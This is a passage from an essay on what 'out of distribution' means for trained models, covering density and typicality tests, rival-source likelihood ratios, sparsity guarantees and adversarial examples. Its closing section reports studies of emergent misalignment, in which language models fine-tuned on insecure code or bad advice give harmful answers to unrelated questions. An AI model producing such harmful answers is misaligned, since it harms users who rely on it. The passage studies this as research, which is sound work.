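- A four-tined fork is in a lake if the training forks had three or five tines. It has training examples on both sides, but none with the same number of tines.
- A fork with two or six tines is in a bay, because it is ordinary in most respects but beyond the training data in one.
- A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is far out at sea.

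On this map, X would probably be in the bay. Its button presses look like any others, but its reward is well above the highest in the sample.

The map depends on knowing which dimensions matter, and a commenter on the essay objected that nobody seems to know this for language models. They wrote that a distribution's shape makes sense for a function of real numbers, but text is a sequence of tokens with no natural order of meaning. One could use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, but the commenter thought this was close to a tautology, since it would define unfamiliar inputs as those unfamiliar to the model. They also worried that there are so many dimensions that covering even a slightly larger region would require vastly more data. They did not think the problem was hopeless, though, because they could still think of prompts that seemed clearly in or out of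 distribution.

The essay's author replied that he didn't know the answer and didn't think anyone else did. He expected the relevant dimensions to depend on training in complicated ways and to include very abstract ones, such as harmlessness or following instructions.

Similarity of wording is easier to measure but can mislead. *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) compared pairs of subject areas, such as chemistry and engineering, and found that similar text did not guarantee similar performance by a language model. Even a good measure would take a lot of computation to apply. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that comparing every training document with every benchmark example is intractable, and trains a classifier to estimate the results instead.

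In his reply, the essay's author raised the further difficulty that people and models may group the same examples differently. Suppose developers train a model on many examples of honesty. An honest answer that nobody can check would seem to them similar to those examples, and so covered by the sample. But the model may already represent "honesty when someone can tell" separately from honesty in general, and the training could mainly affect the narrower version. The unchecked case would then be far from the sample in the model's representation, even though the developers considered it close.

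## Definitions that use probability, typicality or a rival source

Every measure of coverage needs somebody to decide which inputs count as similar. A definition based on probability might seem to avoid that choice, since it could count a point as out of distribution whenever the source makes it improbable enough, whatever it resembles. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use roughly this definition, which covers points that are unlikely under the data distribution or outside its support. They don't claim that it is the right one. They think no universal mathematical definition exists, and that many detection methods define the term only implicitly, through the score they compute.

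### A threshold on probability

The usual rule is to fit a model to the data and reject any input whose probability or density falls below a threshold. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace this rule to a 1994 paper by Bishop, who used it to detect a fifth class of data with a model trained on four. They suspect the rule worked partly because his data had only 16 dimensions.

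If the detector uses the exact probabilities of random play, all button sequences are equally likely. Any threshold that accepts the training runs therefore also accepts X, so X counts as in distribution.

This classification doesn't depend on whether a run wins. Suppose the player favours one button, pressing it 19% of the time and each of the others 9% of the time. A threshold can now separate some runs from others, but only by how often they contain the favoured button. If the winning combination were that button pressed 100 times, X would still be the only run that beats the boss, but it would also be the single most probable run, at about 10^-72, against about 10^-98 for an ordinary run.

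The result also depends on what the record contains. If the record includes only whether the boss was defeated, any sensible threshold rejects the win, as happened under Kaur and colleagues' definition.

### Higher density for foreign pictures

In practice a detector has to use the fitted distribution Q, because nobody knows the source exactly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a threshold on Q could fail badly even for inputs that nobody would call borderline. They trained Glow, a generative model that gives an exact density for any picture, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. In a second test they trained it on pictures of clothing and gave it handwritten digits.

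The results are in bits per dimension, the negative logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the picture. A lower figure means a higher density.

| Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Foreign pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

Each colour photograph has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits per photograph. The density of a house number was therefore roughly 2^3,300 times that of a new photograph of an animal or vehicle. Two other types of generative model showed the same pattern. But a model trained on house numbers gave no higher density to the animals and vehicles.

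There are two possible explanations for this. House numbers might have a high density under the source of the photographs, in which case even a perfect model would fail and the threshold is the wrong rule. Or the model might be wrong about them, so that they have a high density only under Q. Nalisnick and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation, arguing that the house numbers sit inside the range of the photographs, with a similar average and less variation. But that doesn't explain why such pictures never turn up among the photographs.

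### A hundred sixes

Dice can show how this is possible. Imagine a gambling house where everybody cheats a little, with dice that land on six 58% of the time and on each of the other faces 8.4% of the time. In 100 rolls, the single most probable sequence is 100 sixes:

0.58^100 ≈ 2 × 10^-24.

An ordinary sequence has about 58 sixes, with the other numbers scattered among them. Any particular sequence of that kind has a probability of

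0.58^58 × 0.084^42 ≈ 10^-59.

The 100 sixes are about 10^35 times as probable as the ordinary sequence, yet they would make the other players suspect that somebody had brought a different die, even allowing for what is normal in this house.

The ordinary sequence is one of about 6 × 10^57 sequences that contain exactly 58 sixes, and together they have a probability of about 8%. Only one sequence contains 100 sixes.

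Information theory makes this precise with the *typical set*, a set of outcomes that together hold almost all the probability, though it may exclude the single likeliest outcome. For n independent draws from a distribution p, it contains the sequences that satisfy

H − ε ≤ −(1/n) × [log₂ p(x₁) + … + log₂ p(xₙ)] ≤ H + ε.

H is the entropy of p, the average value of −log₂ p for a single draw, and ε is a chosen tolerance. For these dice, H is 1.96 bits. With ε = 0.3, the typical set consists of the sequences with 48 to 68 sixes, which together have about 97% of the probability. A sequence of a hundred sixes averages 0.79 bits per roll, so it is too probable to be in the set.

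The same thing happens with continuous data. Morningstar and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian in 100 dimensions, with a mean of zero and a variance of one in every direction. The density is highest at the centre, where it is about 5 × 10^21 times as high as it is 10 units away. But there is so little volume near the centre that nearly all draws lie in a thin shell about 10 units from it.

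If house numbers resemble the centre of this Gaussian, they can have a high density and still never appear in the sample. Some researchers therefore propose that an input is out of distribution when it lies outside the typical set, whether its density is too low or too high. *SCOPED* (2025) still uses this definition for single pictures and sets its threshold from in-distribution data. Other researchers apply the same idea to monitoring language models.

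### Who chooses the grouping?

For the button sequences, typicality gives the same result as the density threshold. Each press has probability 1/10 and so contributes 3.32 bits, which is also the entropy of a press. Every run, including X, therefore satisfies the condition exactly, even with ε = 0. A fair die has the same problem. A hundred sixes are as typical as any other sequence of a hundred rolls, although most people would find them more suspicious with a fair die than in the crooked gambling house.

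X becomes atypical only if we group the runs by reward, which leaves two outcomes, winning and failing. A win has a surprisal of 332 bits, while the entropy of the outcome is about 3 × 10^-98 bits, so X is far outside the typical set and a failed run is inside it. This matches the intuition that the most successful run is new.

Other groupings give different results. If we group runs by the last button pressed, X's group has a probability of 1/10, so X looks ordinary. If we instead put the first failed run in the sample in one group and all other runs in another, that failed run's group has a probability of 10^-100, making the run exactly as atypical as X was when we grouped by reward. A suitable grouping can make any run atypical, so whether X counts as atypical under this definition depends on the grouping we choose.

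Morningstar and colleagues built a detector that uses several groupings at once. It computes several summary statistics for each training example, estimates how often each value occurs, and flags a new input if its values are rare. Their Gaussian example shows why one statistic may not be enough. At the centre, the first coordinate is zero, its most common value, but the distance from the centre is also zero, and almost no draws come near that. They have a theoretical criterion for a good statistic, but several did equally well on it, so they combined them. In the game, such a detector would flag X if its statistics included the reward or the last column reached, but probably not if they all counted button presses.

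*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) explicitly leaves the choice of concepts to the researcher. It describes each picture by a list of these concepts, and calls a generated picture out of distribution if no training picture has the same combination. If every concept in the combination did appear in training, in its usual position, the picture is *compositionally* out of distribution. If the concepts are the hundred button presses, then X is compositionally out of distribution, because practically every button appeared at every moment somewhere in the sample. The same is true of every new failed run. If the only concept is whether the boss fell, X is out of distribution but not compositionally so, and the failed runs are in distribution.

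Grouping by consequences seems the most sensible choice in the game, because the game computes the reward and people care about it. It is less helpful for a detector meant to catch surprises, since the designer would have to know in advance which consequences to look for. Learning the groups from the sample does not solve this problem, because every sampled run has the same result and nothing in the data marks winning as a separate category.

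### The case against typicality

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary for what counts as in distribution. Their example is a coin with a 75% chance of heads. For 100 tosses, the all-heads sequence lies outside the typical set, although its probability of about 3 × 10^-13 is far higher than that of 75 heads followed by 25 tails, which lies inside the set with a probability of about 4 × 10^-25.

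If we replace that one sequence in the typical set with the 100 heads, the new set is equally small and holds slightly more of the probability. The new set is therefore better if all we want is a small set with nearly all the probability, and under it the 100 heads are in distribution and the mixed sequence is out of distribution. The typical set differs in that its members have almost equal probabilities, but Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should need that.

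The rule "close to 75% heads" is simple and treats all orders alike, whereas the swap singles out one ordinary sequence for no reason. Anyone who defends the rule this way still has to explain why grouping sequences by their number of heads matters. The natural explanation is that somebody who tampers with a coin is much more likely to produce all heads than any particular mixture, but that explanation relies on another possible source.

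Zhang and colleagues also reject typicality as an explanation of the image results. That explanation requires house numbers to lie in the support of the distribution of animals and vehicles, and they find it more plausible that even infinitely many samples from that distribution would include no house numbers. They admit that this can't be tested. If the supports did overlap, a worse model could detect out-of-distribution inputs better than a perfect one. They demonstrate this by treating one trained Glow model as the true source and training another on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted new samples from the source less well than the first did (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but it was slightly better at telling them from celebrity faces.

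Their own explanation is that the models are wrong, and that a tiny error is enough. Suppose the source spreads its probability evenly over a million pictures and never produces another 10,000 foreign pictures. If a model moves 1% of the probability to the foreign pictures, each of them has a probability of 0.01/10,000 = 10^-6, and each genuine picture has 0.99 × 10^-6. The foreign pictures have the higher probability, even though the model generates one only once in a hundred samples. The average log-probability of genuine pictures falls by only about 0.01. With 100 foreign pictures, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to give them the higher probability, and the average falls by about 0.0001.

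If the model gives foreign pictures too high a density, a test that rejects unusually high densities will catch them, whatever the true source looks like. This would explain why typicality tests often work even if the typical set isn't the right definition.

Later research supports the idea that the high densities involve very little probability. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found the same failure in diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, and in many more pairs of data sets. They point out that it occurs when the foreign data are simpler than the training data, meaning that fewer independent variables describe them. A model can concentrate very little probability so tightly around such data that the density becomes very high.

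In their simplified example, the familiar data form a flat disc and the foreign data a thin needle. Both have a length of 1 and a thickness of 10^-7, and the model puts one millionth of its probability on the needle. The needle's density is then about ten times that of the disc, although the model generates a point there only once in a million draws. To treat an input as familiar, their detector therefore requires both a high density and enough local dimensions. It matched or improved on the best results from detectors that used the same kinds of models.

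Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the pictures with the highest density under diffusion models. They found cartoon-like drawings and blurry images, even when the training data contained none. Ordinary sampling doesn't produce such pictures. They are perhaps the closest visual counterpart to the hundred sixes, but they are the likeliest pictures under Q, and the source may not contain them at all.

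Researchers haven't settled on a remedy. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes the problem as a limit on likelihood-based detection, and objects that existing remedies reduce everything a model has learned to one or a few numbers. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restores the expected order of likelihoods by distorting an input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of in-distribution examples. The order holds even when the model receives noise instead of the picture. This suggests that the order comes largely from the comparison with stored examples, and that the method therefore relies on coverage as well as likelihood. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats the problem as rare for data in tables.

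The argument about house numbers doesn't apply to X, because the example specifies the source of the runs, and a density threshold would accept X even with a perfect model of random play. Model error may well explain the failures with pictures, but it can't explain why the threshold accepts X.

### Random play or a skilled player?

If somebody showed us a recording of X and said that it came from random button presses, we would doubt the story long before we accepted the luck. On this view, calling a point out of distribution means that some other source explains it better. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend this definition and give the calculation. Let p be the familiar source, q a rival source, and α the prior probability that an input comes from the rival. After we see x, the probability that it came from the rival is

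P(rival | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α × LR)), where LR = q(x) / p(x).

LR is the *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more probable x is under the rival. Suppose only one run in a billion comes from a skilled player, who plays the winning sequence one time in ten. For X, we then have

- α = 10^-9,
- LR = 0.1 / 10^-100 = 10^99,
- odds in favour of the player ≈ 10^-9 × 10^99 = 10^90 to 1.

X is therefore out of distribution by a very wide margin. The exact prior hardly matters, because the odds favour the player unless α is below about 10^-99. A rival source also explains what was wrong with the hundred sixes. A die that always lands on six gives them a probability of 1, compared with 2 × 10^-24 for the ordinary crooked dice. That die could never produce the mixed sequence.

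The length of the lock matters more. With the same player and prior, the odds that a win was luck are ten million to one on the three-step lock, ten thousand to one on the six-step lock, and even on a ten-step lock. The answer changes gradually with length, whereas the support definition gives the same answer for every length.

The calculation also doesn't separate runs in the same way as the boundary between sampled and unsampled regions. Suppose the player has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting the first 50 presses right, the next one wrong, and then pressing at random. Any particular run like this has a probability of about 10^-52 under the player and 10^-100 under random play. With the same prior, the odds favour the player by about 10^39 to 1, so the calculation flags the run even though it earns no reward and belongs to the region where every training sample fell. Coverage by situations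 reached would also flag it, but grouping by reward would not.

This definition depends on where a point came from, so new evidence about its origin can change whether it counts as out of distribution. If we learn from a trustworthy log that a random number generator chose the presses, the prior for the skilled player falls to practically zero and X is in distribution. The trained model would respond to X the same way with or without the log. The odds of 10^90 to 1 are a reason to suspect the source of the recording, but we can't infer from them alone how well the model will handle it.

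### Which rival?

Zhang and Wischik show that many detectors compare the familiar source with a rival, even when their designers don't describe them that way. A density threshold is the special case where the rival's density is constant, as Bishop pointed out in 1994. In the game, a constant rival gives every button sequence the same probability, as random play does. The rival is therefore identical to the familiar source, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every run and the detector can't distinguish X from any other run.

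Another detector in their survey, by Serrà and colleagues, uses the length of a compressed file. Its score is

S(x) = log₂ p(x) + L(x),

where L is the number of bits that a general-purpose compressor needs for x. A low score counts against the input, because the implied rival favours anything with a short description. Suppose the compressor needs 20 bits for a hundred sixes and 200 for an ordinary sequence of the crooked dice. The sixes score about −59 and the ordinary sequence about +4, so the detector flags the right one.

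It would fail on X, though. If the winning combination has no simple pattern, describing it takes about 332 bits, as with almost any other run, so its score is about zero. A compressor given the rules of the game could describe X very briefly as "the winning run", but those rules would already specify what to look for.

Other detectors use a classifier's own uncertainty. Zhang and Wischik can also write this as a comparison with a rival source, but they know of no work on what that source would look like. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that a classifier trained only on familiar classes can't be expected to recognise unfamiliar inputs. For example, a network that has learned to answer "no win" for every run can be completely certain about X and wrong.

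Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that some choice of rivals is unavoidable. Their result covers any detector that gives each single input a score and uses that score to decide whether to flag it. It holds even if the detector knows the familiar source perfectly, so it is separate from the difficulty of learning a support from samples. If the score is the same for some different inputs, there is another distribution that produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar source. The detector flags inputs from the two equally often, so it does no better than guessing at telling them apart.

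The proof works by rearranging probability among inputs with the same score. Suppose a detector uses only the reward, and every failed run has reward 0. A faulty program replays one recorded failure, except that with probability 10^-100 it plays X. Its rewards have the same distribution as those of random play, so the detector can't distinguish the two. A detector that uses log p does even worse in this game. Every run has the same log p under random play, so the detector can't catch the faulty program or even an expert who wins every time. The typicality score is computed from log p, so it fails in the same way.

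Adding statistics to the score may catch the faulty program, but the score will still miss some other distribution. If there is one specific rival, the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible detection rate for any given rate of false alarms, but it can be useless against a different rival. Zhang and colleagues conclude that anyone making a claim about a detector needs to state which alternative distributions the claim covers. Likewise, X is out of distribution relative to skilled players, but not relative to a program with one stuck button, because that program would almost never play the winning sequence.

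### Four types of difference

Farquhar and Gal (2022) argue in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* that the term has become ambiguous, a wider problem that stating the alternatives also helps with. They criticise the standard definition, which covers data from any different distribution, and argue that people may believe they have made progress on such data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. By that definition, even the filtered version of random play counts as different from the original.

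Farquhar and Gal propose four types in its place: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. These classify distributions, so none of them applies to a single run like X. On a natural reading of the names, X could come from several of them. Skilled human play is related to random play, since the game and its rules are the same. Someone who read the game's code and wrote down the winning presses would be a synthetic source. A transformed distribution, such as the same random runs with the screen's colours inverted, would be no more likely to contain X than the original.

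The complement type looks like the closest match, but if it means whatever the training distribution leaves out, the original dispute remains, because X is outside the sampled region but inside D. A lucky win by the random player fits none of the four types, since the source hasn't changed.

There is some evidence that the type of difference affects which detector works. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes background shifts, such as a change of style, from semantic shifts, such as a new category. Across 14 pairs of English data sets, language-model density was better than classifier confidence at detecting background shifts and worse at detecting semantic ones. X would be an extreme semantic shift, because its button presses have the same background statistics as any other run and only their effect in the game is new.

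## What training determines about a region it never sampled

Training chooses a fitted distribution Q by how well it matches the data, so we can calculate how much of that match depends on winning runs. That calculation gives a first test of the competing definitions.

### The divergence in three parts

A common measure of how far Q is from D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. It takes the logarithm of how many times more probable an outcome is under D than under Q, and averages it over draws from D:

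KL(D‖Q) = Σ D(x) × ln[D(x) / Q(x)].

The divergence is zero only if Q and D are identical. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Let d be the probability of the winning region D1 under D, and q its probability under Q. The divergence is then the sum of these terms:

- d × ln(d/q) + (1 − d) × ln[(1 − d)/(1 − q)], which compares how D and Q divide their probability between winning and failing
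- d × (the divergence within D1, after conditioning both distributions on winning)
- (1 − d) × (the divergence within D2, after conditioning both on failing)

In the game, d is 10^-100. Suppose play continues after the boss, so there are many different winning runs, and Q gets them so badly wrong that the divergence within D1 is a million nats. That error adds only 10^6 × 10^-100 = 10^-94 nats to the total divergence.

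Training can't minimise this divergence directly, because it has only the sample. It minimises the sample loss instead, which is the sum of −ln Q(x) over the sampled runs. On average over possible samples, the loss per run equals the divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on Q, so a low sample loss usually indicates a low divergence. But if all N runs fall in D2, the sample loss is

−N × ln(1 − q) − Σ ln Q(x | D2).

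The fit within D1 no longer appears. The winning region enters only through q, its total probability, which has little effect. The table uses a sample of a million to compare some models that match D perfectly on failed runs.

| What the model gets wrong | Change in total sample loss | True divergence per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A million nats of error within D1 | 0 | 10^-94 nats |
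| Gives D1 a probability of 10^-7 | +0.1 nats | 10^-7 nats |
| Gives D1 a probability of zero | −10^-94 nats | infinite |

The model in the third row assigns wins a probability 10^93 times too high, yet the sample is only about 1.1 times as probable under the correct model as under this one. That difference is too small to detect, because estimating how often the player presses each of the ten buttons already shifts the total sample loss by about 4.5 nats on average.

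In the last row, the model gives wins zero probability. This makes the true divergence infinite but slightly lowers the sample loss, because the model can spread the freed probability over failed runs. A million failures therefore limit q to at most a few in a million but set no lower limit.

The commenter who doubted that training constrains such outputs made this argument in general terms. Theorems about fitted models tend to work because the sample contains many points similar to the one in question, and a flexible model at its optimum has to match them. An exponentially small part of the source has an exponentially small effect on the loss, so reaching the optimum barely constrains what the model does there. Being in the support therefore gives no more assurance about the model's output on X here than it did with average error.

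### Assumptions that reach beyond the sample

A trained model still gives some answer for X. Linear regression is a simple case in which we can see where such an answer comes from. Suppose we have 100 inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and each output is a linear function of the input plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the fitted mean at an input x is

√[1/100 + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²],

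where x̄ is the average input, about 0.5, and the sum in the denominator is about 8.3. At x = 0.5 the standard error is 0.1. At x = 10, far from all the data, it is about 3.3, which may still be accurate enough to be useful.

Both figures hold only if the relation is linear. Suppose it has a slight bend, an extra 0.4 × (x − 0.5)². Between 0 and 1 this adds at most 0.1, far too little to notice in 100 noisy points, but at 10 it adds 36. Fitting a quadratic curve to allow for a bend raises the standard error at 0.5 only from 0.1 to 0.15, but at 10 it raises it from 3.3 to about 121. Almost all the apparent precision at 10 came from assuming a straight line.

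The standard error formula includes the distance from x to the sampled inputs, but not the support of the source. If the source also produced an input of 10 once in 10^100 draws, 10 would be in the support, but the standard error there would still be 3.3. This favours the coverage definition, although the formula gives the right standard error only if the fitted curve is of the right kind.

In the game, a good assumption can make up for the missing wins. Suppose a model treats presses as independent and estimates each button's frequency from the 100 million presses in the sample. It will typically give the winning sequence a probability within about 3% of the correct 10^-100, although it has never seen a win. This works because random presses are independent. The same assumption doesn't help the model predict the screens that appear after the boss falls.

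A second model could memorise the sample, giving each of the million runs a probability of one in a million. Its loss on the sample is 13.8 nats per run, compared with 230 for the model with independent presses, but it gives zero probability to X and to practically every new failed run, so fresh data would immediately show that it was wrong. A third model could copy the one with independent presses but move a probability of 10^-7 to X, and fresh data would not detect the change.

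*Inductive bias is* whatever in the model and training method determines which function the model learns when several fit the sample equally well. It includes the form of the model, its starting weights, the learning rate and when training stops. Inductive bias almost entirely determines the model's output for X.

### What sparsity buys

Theorists have tried to state which biases are enough for a guarantee outside the training distribution. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, begin with a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs that all happen to have a red top-left pixel. One rule that fits the photographs ignores the pixel. Another gives the same answers as the first when the pixel is red, but swaps "cat" and "dog" when it is yellow. The paper treats this as a modern version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1946 puzzle.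 All our evidence that emeralds are green also fits the claim that they are "grue", meaning green until some future date and blue afterwards.

Their starting point is the classic result that enough samples make every rule consistent with them accurate on the same source, provided that the true rule belongs to a class with a finite VC dimension. To extend this to a different test distribution D′, Aaronson and colleagues use the *weight ratio*:

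ρ(ε) = the smallest value of D(E) / D′(E), over all events E with D′(E) of at least ε.

(Strictly, this is the greatest lower bound, since there may be no event that reaches it.) If the ratio is well above zero, nothing common in the test distribution was very rare in training. A rule with an error of at least ε on the test distribution has an error of at least ε × ρ(ε) on the training distribution. The classic theorem then applies with ε × ρ(ε) in place of ε, and the required sample size grows by a factor of slightly more than 1/ρ(ε).

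Let D′ be random play conditioned on winning. On the three-step lock, the weight ratio is one in a thousand, so the theorem requires somewhat more than a thousand times the usual sample. On the hundred-step lock, laboratory A samples unfiltered random play and has a ratio of 10^-100, so the theorem applies but requires a sample too large to collect. Laboratory B's filtered source has a ratio of zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee. In this setting, the support definition separates a ratio of zero from any positive ratio, but whether the guarantee is useful depends on how large the ratio is.

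Aaronson and colleagues say that a ratio of zero is common in the cases people care about, and this is where they bring in sparsity. A rule is *k-sparse* if it depends on at most k of the n features that describe an input. Suppose the true rule f is k-sparse, and let A be the set of features that affect either f or the learned rule h. With a sample of roughly

(VC dimension for k features + k × log n) / ε,

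up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, every k-sparse rule that fits the sample has, with high probability, an error of at most ε on every test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features in A. All other features may change arbitrarily. If the match on A is only approximate, the sample has to grow by a factor of about 1/r, where r is a lower bound on the weight ratio computed from those features alone.

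The term k × log n comes from not knowing which features matter, and it is small. With two relevant features out of a million, it is about 28, and doubling the total number of features adds only 1.4.

The set A has to include the features used by the learned rule as well as those used by the true rule. Suppose the true rule depends only on a feature x₁, and another feature x₂ is 0 throughout training. A rule that returns x₁ when x₂ is 0, and the opposite of x₁ when x₂ is 1, makes no mistakes in training but is always wrong on a test where x₂ is always 1. Limiting the search to 1-sparse rules excludes this rule because it uses two features. If the search allows two features, training can select it, and the theorem then gives no guarantee for this test because x₂ differs between training and test.

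Sparsity therefore helps with new values of features that don't matter, but X has a new value of a feature that does. If the features are the hundred presses, the true rule for winning depends on all of them, so no feature is left outside A. If one of the features is the last column reached, the rule depends on that feature alone, but no sampled run reached column 100, so the weight ratio on A is still 10^-100. Sparsity even favours the rule "the player never wins", which uses no features.

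What counts as a feature also matters. Goodman pointed out that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words we take as basic. A second set of theorems by Aaronson and colleagues partly deals with this by letting the rule depend on a few combinations of features instead of a few individual features, so rotating the coordinates makes no difference. The training and test distributions then have to match on those combinations.

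The paper also includes an experiment with census data. The researchers trained models on about 80% of 81,451 Californians to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then tested them on the remaining Californians and on 58,797 Texans. A penalty on the coefficients controlled how many of the 711 columns of data each model used. With about 102 columns, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each of the two classes) was 87.5% on the held-out Californians and 86.8% on the Texans. With about 702 columns, the figures were 87.6% and 77.3%. The two models performed almost equally on Californians, so that test didn't reveal how much worse the second would do in Texas. Aaronson and colleagues measured each column's shift between the states separately, so they present the result as an association between sparsity and accuracy, not as a check of their theorem's conditions.

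### Errors on the source itself

The experiment with two concentric spheres, mentioned earlier as an example of a tiny average error, suggests that these problems also arise outside winning runs and other rare categories that we can name. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on 50 million points spread uniformly over the spheres in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors when tested on 10 million new points from each sphere.

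They then searched for points that the network misclassified. Starting from a random point, they repeatedly moved it in the direction that increased the network's loss, putting it back on its sphere after each step. The search found such errors, and on the inner sphere the average distance from a random point to the nearest one found was 0.18. The closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart, so errors were much nearer to typical points than those points were to each other.

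The simpler network described earlier, with its ellipsoidal boundary, classifies every point correctly only if all 500 of its coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 were outside that range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at 10^-20. A random point on a sphere has its length spread over all 500 directions, so the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. They don't cancel for a point that lies almost entirely along an axis with a bad coefficient, but random sampling practically never produces such a point.

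When each was trained on 50 million points, the simpler network got every coefficient right, while the ordinary network still had errors, so the difference came from the form of the model. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another example, a method that links points closer than a suitable threshold. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while points on the outer sphere are further from each other and from the inner ones. The method therefore makes almost no errors after training on a modest sample, even when someone deliberately searches for them. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) suggests that the original networks' mistakes reflect uncertainty that ordinary training leaves out, since the labels contain no noise.

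Gilmer and colleagues also started the simpler network from a perfect boundary and continued training. Its average loss fell, but the loss on the worst points rose, and after 1,000 steps the search found errors again. Training moved the network away from a correct solution because another solution had a lower average loss.

None of the definitions singles out the misclassified points in these results. The points are in the support and have the same density as any other point on their sphere. Plain distance to the sample doesn't distinguish them either, because the spheres are symmetrical and no direction is more likely than another to be far from the training points. The coverage definition gives a useful warning about X, but a network can also be wrong about points that are as well covered as the rest.

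### Narrow training with broad effects

A model uses the same weights for every input, so a change that improves its fit to the sample can alter its answers anywhere, including in regions with no training samples. The clearest evidence comes from fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data.

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that Betley's team used 6,000 training examples, and that misaligned answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions and 6% of responses to 48 preregistered questions. When the team trained on nearly identical code presented as material for a security course,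 the harmful answers to unrelated questions largely disappeared.

When a model is fine-tuned on coding tasks, questions about everyday life are out of distribution for the fine-tuning data under the support definition and under any reasonable measure of coverage. The loss therefore doesn't directly constrain the model's answers to those questions, but fine-tuning may still change them.

Other groups have produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice instead of code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models on 168 unrelated prompts and reports misaligned answers in 26.8% of responses after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the rate for Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial data.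 These figures aren't directly comparable, since the rate depends heavily on the questions and on the model that judges the answers.

The effect is real but far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They counted a model as affected only if training on insecure code made its answers significantly worse than training on secure code did. Only two of the 12 met this standard in both training runs, which used different random seeds. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter model failed to reproduce the original control result. Misaligned answers made up 1.8% to 5.2% of the total after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after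 training on the educational version.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight open models fine-tuned on the same 13 data sets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They removed test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible rate. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no change, so the prompts alone don't explain the effect.

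Every model received the same narrow data, so this range must come largely from the models and how they responded to the training method. Some of it may not be a change in disposition. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability. Training may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual architecture, because the method adjusted only some parts of it. Each combination of model and data had only one training run.

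The training procedure also affects how a model behaves in regions it never sampled. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the narrow task before broad misalignment appeared. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't save copies, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. Two models can therefore be almost equally good at writing insecure code and behave quite differently on other inputs.

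This is a little hard to reconcile with Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that broad misalignment usually grew as the loss on the narrow data fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on a 32-billion-parameter model, but none gave an equal or lower training loss with clearly better behaviour on other questions. The two findings may be compatible, because the loss can keep falling after a model has mostly learned the task. If so, training harder on the narrow data pushes the model towards the broad solution, at least with the methods they tried. They cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues in which a generally misaligned solution was easier to reach than one limited to the narrow subject, which is another case of inductive bias, here favouring the broader change.

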